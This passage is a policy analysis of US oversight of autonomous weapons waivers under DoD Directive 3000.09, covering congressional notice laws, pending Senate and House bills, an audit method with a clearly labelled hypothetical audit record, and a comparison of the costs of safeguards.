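| Fiscal 2024 act, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days | Description of the change and the reasons for it | No rule in the summary |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through December 31, 2029 | A "comprehensive report"; the fiscal 2026 act added legal reviews | No rule in the summary |
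| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor directive | Within 30 days after the waiver | Rationale, description of the weapon or technology, anticipated duration | Unclassified, with a classified annex if the Secretary finds one necessary |

#### Notice of changes to the directive

Section 251 gives Congress a way to find out whether the Pentagon has issued the update the President ordered in June 2026. If the department changed the directive on September 3, the last permitted day, the committees should have received notice by October 3. A committee that has received no notice can reasonably ask whether the 2023 text still applies. Staff should also ask about classified changes, because a classified annex could alter the waiver clause without changing the published directive.

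#### The annual report

A weapon that troops are using after its senior review was waived should appear in the annual report, because the report covers deployment as well as approval. But the report covers only lethal weapons. An autonomous device that dazzled people in a crowd would need senior review, so waiving that review would require notice under section 1061, though the device might not appear in the annual report.

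Committee staff can use the annual report to check the waiver notices. If a notice gives an anticipated duration of 90 days and the next annual report lists the weapon as still deployed after that period, either the Deputy Secretary has extended the waiver, the three senior officials have since approved the weapon, or troops are using it without permission. Staff will lose this check after 2029 unless Congress extends the annual reporting requirement, although the requirement to send waiver notices has no end date.

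#### Notice of a waiver

The duty to give notice of a waiver is now permanent law under section 130g of Title 10, the body of law that governs the armed forces. The section also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid the duty by renumbering its autonomy policy.

The law requires little detail in the notice. The notice doesn't have to state who requested the waiver, whether a reviewing official objected, what tests the weapon has passed or where troops may use it. It does have to give the waiver's anticipated duration, which should at least make someone in the Deputy Secretary's office consider how long the waiver should last. But the anticipated duration doesn't limit the waiver, and "until the end of hostilities" would probably satisfy the law.

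The notice can also arrive well after the first strike. If soldiers receive a munition the day after the Deputy Secretary signs the waiver, they can use it for four weeks before Congress receives the notice. The law does not require anyone to publish the notice. Even an unclassified notice can stay in a committee's files, although the committee could release it much more easily than a classified one.

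Section 1061 also does not mention waivers that predate it, so a committee that wants a complete record has to ask for the older ones separately.

### Bills that would change the rules

#### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The next annual defense act could change both the review and the waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) identifies the House bill as H.R. 8800 and the Senate bill as S. 4784. On July 14, 2026, a motion to start work on the Senate bill failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senators took up the question again on July 27. The final act's contents were still unsettled in October, when National Law Review wrote about the Senate committee's plan for a robotics command.

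The Senate committee's text would put the existing senior review into law. The Arms Control Association reports that it largely follows the bill from Democratic Senators Coons and Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The text would also require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

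The association's account doesn't say whether the committee kept the waiver, which is the first thing to check in the final act. If the law contains the two approvals but no exception, the Deputy Secretary can't waive them under an internal directive. The rapid acquisition statute, which lets officials waive laws on testing and fielding for urgently needed equipment, might then be the only way around the review. Congress could block that too, but it would have to do so explicitly.

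The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, directing it to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." Many headquarters use planning software, and it changes often, so waiver requests could become much more common if the senior review grew to cover it.

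Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has urged Congress to write the Pentagon's revised rules into law once the department issues them. That would make the rules harder to reverse, including any loose waiver clause they contained.

#### Gillibrand's bill

Two separate Senate bills would restrict autonomous weapons much more. Neither contains a waiver for urgent military need.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would ban autonomous weapons except for some defensive and non-lethal ones. To field any other, the Secretary of Defense would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution that named the weapon and its missions. The request would include:

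- an explanation of why semi-autonomous weapons can't do the job
- limits on place, time and type of target
- the General Counsel's written opinion that the intended use is lawful
- a plan to prevent unauthorized action and unintended escalation
- a description of the human judgment that people would exercise.

The authorization would expire after three years. To renew it, the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

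In an emergency, the bill would relax only the deadline for notifying Congress. The Secretary would normally notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence military AI, which includes autonomous weapons. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment, but would still need the joint resolution.

#### Schiff's bill

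The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8, 2026, would put both approvals into law for weapons that use AI in decisions about force. The reviewing officials would be the same as in the 2023 directive, and the checklists would be very similar.

The updated loitering munition from the earlier sections would have trouble meeting one of the bill's design rules. The rule would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications from selecting and engaging targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator", which is roughly what the munition is designed to do. The rule mentions general classes of target as well as individual ones, so the Army might argue that an operator who chose "armored vehicles" before launch had selected the class. But the operator wouldn't have selected the individual tank,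 and the rule lists individual targets first.

Schiff's bill would also give the Secretary a year from enactment to review weapons already in service and stop using any that failed its rules on design, testing and prohibited uses. That review wouldn't check for the two senior approvals, so a weapon with an old waiver could pass. The weapon might still appear in a separate report, due every six months, on fielded systems that don't comply with the act as a whole. The report would include the justification for keeping each system and a plan to fix or retire it.

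Each of these bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. They matter mainly as a source of safeguards that Congress or the Pentagon could attach to a waiver.

### How to audit a waiver

The 2023 directive doesn't assign anyone to audit waivers. The Pentagon's inspector general, GAO or a congressional committee's staff could do it, and a careful service would check its own file first. An auditor may have to get test results, contracts and launch records from three different organizations. National Law Review describes a joint task force that handles operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, while the services do most of the buying.

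#### Confirm that the weapon needed review

The auditor first establishes which version of the directive applied on the day of the decision, then which software the weapon was running. They can then check every mode of that software against the exemptions.

If the weapon was exempt from review, the file should record that the waiver was unnecessary so that nobody treats it as a precedent. It is a more serious mistake if a weapon that needed review received neither review nor a waiver, and this is harder to find because there is no waiver file. To find such weapons, the auditor has to sample the documents in which program offices declared their weapons exempt and check the reasoning. Staff who know about a misclassified weapon could help, and Schiff's bill would require procedures for them to report concerns about military AI anonymously when appropriate.

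#### Find the request, the stated need and the decision

The request should come from one of the four officials named in the waiver clause, and the decision from the Deputy Secretary. The decision must come before the step it excuses. If the Deputy Secretary signed a week after soldiers first used the weapon, they would have used it without permission, even if the Deputy Secretary would have given it earlier.

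The auditor should judge the need by what officials could have known when they decided. The request may still have been sound even if the enemy's jammers broke down a week later. The auditor should also compare the request with the notice to Congress. If the request describes munitions lost to jamming and the notice cites competition with China, someone should explain the difference.

#### Check the legal review and the tests

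A full waiver under the 2023 text still requires the weapon to be tested and a legal review to be arranged, so records of both should exist. The auditor has to check that those records cover the software version troops have. A favorable report on version 2.0 is weak evidence about version 2.1 if the update changed how the weapon selects targets.

The conditions have to match too. Tests in empty desert don't support a waiver for use near towns, however many the weapon passed.

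#### Compare actual use with the permitted use

The updated munition destroys itself and any data it recorded after losing its link, so a legal duty to keep target selection data wouldn't preserve those records. The operator's control unit survives, though, and can store the search area, time limit, permitted target type and software version for every launch. Those four entries are enough to determine whether the operator stayed within the waiver, but not what the munition hit.

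To establish the result of a strike, the auditor needs video from another aircraft or a report from someone who reached the site. The audit should record unobserved strikes as unknown, because counting them as successes would make the weapon look safer in places where nobody was watching.

The auditor should also check where the weapons have gone. Human Rights Watch points out that the 2023 directive allows foreign sales and transfers with the usual export approvals, and that the United States then loses exclusive control of the weapon. A limit in the Deputy Secretary's memo might not bind an ally's soldiers, so the Deputy Secretary should state in the memo whether anyone may transfer the weapon.

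#### Ask whether the need still exists

The simplest test of whether a waiver is still needed is to repeat the measurement that justified it. If the request relied on the share of munitions lost to jamming, the auditor asks for the current share. The alternatives that officials rejected as too slow may also have arrived by the time of the audit.

### A sample audit record

The record below is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. The Army has obtained a waiver for the updated munition. Day 0 is the day the Deputy Secretary signed the waiver, and the audit takes place on day 60.

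| Item | What the file contains | Auditor's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | Software 2.0 searches a chosen area for armored vehicles after losing its link | Needed review; no exemption fits |
| Request | Vice Chairman, day −4; jamming defeated 63 of 80 launches in a month | Supported; launch logs show 61 of 80 |
| Decision | Deputy Secretary waives both approvals for 90 days, citing the 2023 text | Valid |
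| Permitted use | Armored vehicles in open desert, at least 10 km from any town; no transfers | Clear enough to check |
| Legal review | Lawyers cleared version 2.0 on day −2 | Done before first use on day 3 |
| Tests | No attacks in 80 desert searches with only civilian vehicles present | Done, but the sample is small |
| Notice to Congress | Sent on day 26; gives jamming as the reason and 90 days as the duration | On time and consistent with the request |
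| Launches | 140, of which 6 had search areas less than 10 km from a town | Six outside the waiver |
| Software change | Version 2.1, installed on day 35, can also attack trucks | Outside the waiver; no tests or legal review |
| Results of strikes | Video of 49; nothing on the other 91 | Harm to civilians unknown |
| Present need | New radios have cut losses to 9 of 75 launches | Much weaker than on day 0 |

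The Deputy Secretary had good grounds for this waiver, but the Army then went beyond it twice. The six launches near towns may have a simple explanation, such as an outdated map, and the auditor should ask the units involved. The software change is worse because it affects every munition that received it. The Army should go back to version 2.0 until it has a review or a new waiver that covers trucks.

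The 80 test searches without a mistake can't confidently rule out an error rate as high as 3.7 percent, or one search in 27. If the munition had a 3.7 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle in each search, it would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.963^80) of completing 80 searches without a mistake. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the Army would need about 300 error-free searches.

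The 49 videos can't supply the missing information either. Surveillance drones mostly fly where jamming is light, so the recorded strikes probably come from the easier parts of the front.

The auditor would recommend that the Deputy Secretary reconsider the waiver now rather than on day 90, because the older software might be good enough for the present need with the new radios. Commanders could disagree, since losing 12 percent of launches still matters, and they should be heard before the decision.

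### Which safeguards are worth their cost

The 2023 waiver clause contains no conditions, but the Deputy Secretary could already write any of these safeguards into a waiver memo, except approval by Congress. The delays are rough estimates, except where a law or bill sets the period.

| Safeguard | Who has enacted or proposed it | Delay before first use | Failure it would catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
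| Expiry date | Gillibrand's bill, for authorizations by Congress | None | The weapon stays in use after the need ends |
| Limits on place and target | Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills | Hours | Troops use the weapon where nobody tested it |
| Minimum set of tests | Both bills; Senate committee | Days to weeks | The software attacks the wrong things |
| Review after fielding | Schiff's bill; Senate committee's incident repository | None | Faults appear in combat or the enemy adapts |
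| Notice within 30 days after a waiver | Already law | None | The reasons are weak or waivers become routine |
| Notice 15 days before deployment | Gillibrand's bill | Up to 15 days | The same, but before anyone uses the weapon |
| Approval by Congress | Gillibrand's bill | Perhaps 50 days or more | The Pentagon misjudges the need or the risk |

#### Expiry and limits on use

An expiry date is the easiest safeguard to add. Gillibrand's three-year limit would be too long for a waiver based on urgency, because the senior review could surely finish in that time. Ninety days seems more reasonable, with renewal requests due a few weeks before the waiver expires so that a missed deadline doesn't take the weapon away from troops who are using it.

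Her condition for renewal would suit a short waiver well. If an official has to certify that troops kept to the limits, someone has to read the launch records. Reading them in the sample case would have revealed the six launches near towns and the new software.

Limits on place and target take only hours to write, but they make the weapon less useful. A munition that can't operate near towns won't help soldiers defending one. How well the limits work also depends on how they are enforced. Software that rejects a search area near a town is much safer than an instruction in a manual, though it takes longer to build and needs an accurate map.

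#### Tests before use and review afterwards

A minimum set of tests would take longer than any other safeguard the Pentagon could adopt by itself, and it addresses the most serious failure. Both bills call for realistic tests no matter how urgent the purchase is. Schiff's bill would also require the tests to include a realistic civilian presence.

If testers can run 30 searches a day, the 300 clean searches from the sample case would take ten days. Using the earlier invented figure of one life saved every five days, two people would die because of the wait, or none if the factory needed ten days anyway. A single mistaken attack on a bus could kill many more. If the weapon saved several lives a day, a Deputy Secretary might instead accept 100 searches and a tighter limit on where troops could use it.

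Review after fielding causes no delay, but reviewers find faults only after they have appeared in combat. It is most useful when it includes near misses, as the Senate committee's repository would. If someone sees a munition turn toward an ambulance and break off at the last moment, for example, reviewers can learn of the problem without anyone having been killed.

Monitoring takes staff, so a waiver memo that orders it should name the person who will do it. GAO's October 2026 review of military AI projects, which KJZZ summarizes, recommended that the Pentagon spell out the responsibilities and meeting schedules of the office that oversees AI and deal with its shortage of staff.

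#### Notice and approval by Congress

Notice to Congress helps expose weak reasons for a waiver, because committee staff can see that a service has asked for its fifth in a year, or that the "urgent" need is an exercise next spring. Staff can't test a munition's targeting in 15 days, so notice is unlikely to reveal bad software. Requiring notice in advance would add up to 15 days' delay, or three lives on the same invented figure, without making the weapon much safer.

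Shortening the existing notice deadline from 30 days to 48 hours would be a better trade-off. The waiver memo would already contain the reasons, description and duration, so the Pentagon could prepare the notice in an hour or two, and the committees could start asking questions before most of the munitions had left the depot. Human Rights Watch's request for transparent reviews would go further. The department could meet part of it by publishing the number of waivers each year, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

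Gillibrand's requirement for a joint resolution is the strongest and slowest check on the Pentagon's judgment. Her bill would allow 30 days to introduce the resolution and another 20 before it left committee automatically. It limits debate in the Senate to ten hours but sets no similar limit for the House. Congress can act in a day or two, as it might after a heavy defeat, but if it used the full 50 days, the delay would lead to ten deaths, on the invented figure, before either chamber had voted. That delay is hard to defend for a munition that has passed its tests and will stay in the desert, but easier to defend for a weapon that targets people in cities, where a mistake could kill far more civilians and no ten-day test would settle the question.
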